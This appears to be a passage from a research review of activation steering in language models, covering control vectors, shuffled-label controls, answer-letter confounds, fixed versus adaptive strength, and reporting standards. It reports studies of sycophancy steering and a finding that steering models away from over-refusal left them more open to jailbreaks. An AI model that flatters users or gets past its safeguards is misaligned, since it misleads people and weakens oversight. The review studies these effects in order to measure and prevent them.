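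### Showing that the direction matters

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the steering vector captures the behaviour, because any large disturbance might shift the answers. Control vectors test for this. Raj's random vectors of equal length, described earlier, were one of three kinds of control, each with 20 vectors per setting:

| Control vector | Average gain | Settings where steering beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls |
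|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.1 points | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.1 points | 79 of 109 |
| Random, equal off-target effect | 0.3 points | 92 of 109 |

Equal length is the easiest control to beat, because later layers often respond less to random directions. The equal off-target control corrects for this by adjusting the random vector's coefficient until it disturbs unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, *p*, and with it, *q*:

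$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

It is zero if steering changes nothing, and about 0.09 if steering shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 70% and 30%.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used the same idea with 320 random vectors on one behaviour, resistance to sycophancy, at one layer of Qwen3-14B. On average, the random vectors had 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, a far larger share than in Raj's results. The two results may still be compatible, because Raj averaged over settings meant to increase a behaviour and settings meant to decrease it. A disturbance that always favoured the same answer would largely cancel out in that average. Reporting the random-vector results separately for each direction would avoid this cancellation.

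Shuffling the labels tests whether the effect depends on knowing which example in each pair is positive. The researcher swaps the positive and negative examples in a random half of the pairs, computes the average difference again, and rescales it to the original length. The resulting vector often still produces the behaviour. Suppose each pair's difference has 3 units along the steering vector and 4 units in a direction unique to that pair. Random swaps shrink both parts of the average to a similar extent, and rescaling restores both. The cosine between the shuffled vector and the original then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, regardless of the number of pairs. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.577, and about a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5.

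Individual shuffled vectors can steer strongly towards or away from the behaviour, even though their average effect is near zero. This probably explains why Raj's steering vectors beat the shuffled controls less often than they beat the random ones. Researchers who use this control should report how closely the shuffled vectors align with the original vector.

Some steering vectors fail even the easiest control. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering on models that classify chest X-rays.

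In one of them, CheXOne, all three vectors selected in the radiology study fell within or near the range of 20 random vectors at the same layer and scale.

If a steering vector outperforms random vectors, its direction matters, but other directions may work too. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector still had 73% of its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that many different vectors changed behaviour in the same way. A successful vector can still be used, but these results are a reason not to treat it as the model's representation of the concept.

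The test questions need controls too, because steering can favour an answer's letter rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then changed what the letters meant. With the original letters, the steering effect was 4.63 in log-likelihood. After one reassignment, steering still favoured the original letter by 3.00, while its effect on the original meaning was −0.33. The problem appeared mainly in later layers, and on another dataset steering followed the meaning more than the letter. Varying the letters between questions, both when building the vector and when testing it, guards against this problem.

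A vector can also improve test scores without having the intended effect. Luo and colleagues tested vectors against sycophancy on 64 facts, with a user who asserted either a wrong answer or the right one. In two models, each scored in two ways, steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. It also lowered three of the four when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. Steering may simply have made the models more inclined to disagree.

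### Whether better tuning can solve the problem

On one view, steering seems brittle mainly because users choose poor settings and report them selectively. The stability of Raj's behavioural gains best supports this view. Better vectors also help. Xenos and colleagues added a single tuned vector at one layer and beat every other activation method they tested in all 12 comparisons. On AxBench, their vector scored 75% to 151% higher than a difference of means, though prompting scored higher still. When the two settings for constructing the vector were fixed in advance, their method still won ten of the 12 comparisons. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that some failures of fixed vectors come from how researchers build them.

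Le and Le take the opposing view that brittleness is structural, built into adding one fixed vector to every input. Braun suggests that a constant shift may be too simple to reproduce what the model does when it shows a behaviour, and that different prompts may need very different strengths. Anti-steerable inputs are the clearest support for this view, because no positive coefficient can push every prompt the right way if the vector has opposite effects on different prompts.

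*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that different combinations of underlying concepts can produce the same difference vector but opposite steering effects. A researcher therefore can't predict the sign of the effect from the vector alone, but can determine it by testing on validation prompts, at least for prompts of the same kind.

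A steering setting can pass sensible checks and still weaken a protection that the checks didn't cover. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This happened even when the researchers built the steering vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

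Other changes to the prompt have had less consistent effects. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one coefficient for each method and kept it fixed under changes such as role-play instructions and a different prompt template. Role-play instructions lowered CAA's control score on hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67 in Llama-2-7B. In the other three models, neither change lowered the score by more than 0.05.

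Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether the fixed strength is the cause in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They chose a strength for each method on English prompts and reused it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The scores below are changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
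|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Trained vector (SSV) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token (S-PSR) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

With the two fixed vectors, the concept carried over to the other languages but the damage grew, which did not happen with the method that adjusts its strength. This suggests that a fixed strength causes part of the brittleness, although the methods also train their vectors differently. Adapting to the input isn't enough by itself. FLAS computes its changes from the activations, but it kept only 43% of its overall improvement in the new languages.

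The tuning view is well supported for average results on two-answer questions like those used in the search, but it can't explain why a fixed vector pushes some prompts the wrong way. The evidence is less decisive for free text and unusual prompts, because Raj selected settings on two-answer questions and the safeguards Goyal and Daumé tested covered plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A stronger test would include long answers and several kinds of prompt change in the search, then measure failures on a kind left out of it. If failures remained common at every setting, tuning would be unlikely to fix them.

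### What to report

A layer, a coefficient and an example of steered text are not enough for anyone else to judge a result. A useful report would include the following:

| Information | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, layer numbering and steered token positions | Others need them to repeat the intervention |
| How the researcher built the vector, its length, the coefficient and the relative strength | A coefficient has no fixed meaning by itself |
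| Every layer and strength in the search, and the data behind the choice | A wide search on the test data can produce a lucky winner |
| Behaviour and damage at every strength, including zero | One good point doesn't show how close the text is to collapse |
| Confidence intervals and the accepted loss for each capability | A small sample can hide a large loss |
| The share of prompts that move the wrong way | An average can hide opposite effects |
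| Full-length answers, with a count of broken or unfinished ones | Two-answer questions miss this damage |
| Control vectors, and results for both signs of the coefficient | A general disturbance can look like control |
| Frozen-setting results on new kinds of prompt, and a prompting baseline | Users need to know whether steering adds anything |

Giving the strength in two units makes it easier to compare studies. *Genesis Steering* (2026) does this by reporting both its nominal coefficient α, which applies to a vector of length 1, and the equivalent multiple of the raw difference of means:

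$$c = \frac{\alpha s}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

where *s* is a scale for the layer. With α = 4, *s* = 2 and a raw vector of length 16, *c* is 0.5, so the intervention adds half the raw vector.

Whole curves also make comparisons between methods fairer. Yang and colleagues found that stronger control generally came with more side effects, so one method can look better than another because its developers stopped at a different strength. Comparing methods at equal control or equal side effects avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues' own comparison may still favor some methods, because they steered at layer 20 for every single-layer method in both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, and some methods might do better at another layer.

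Negative results also need to be checked. Luo and colleagues recommend testing vectors with a known alignment to the target direction, to find out how strong an effect must be for the test to detect it. Without that check, steering may appear to have failed only because the test had too few questions.
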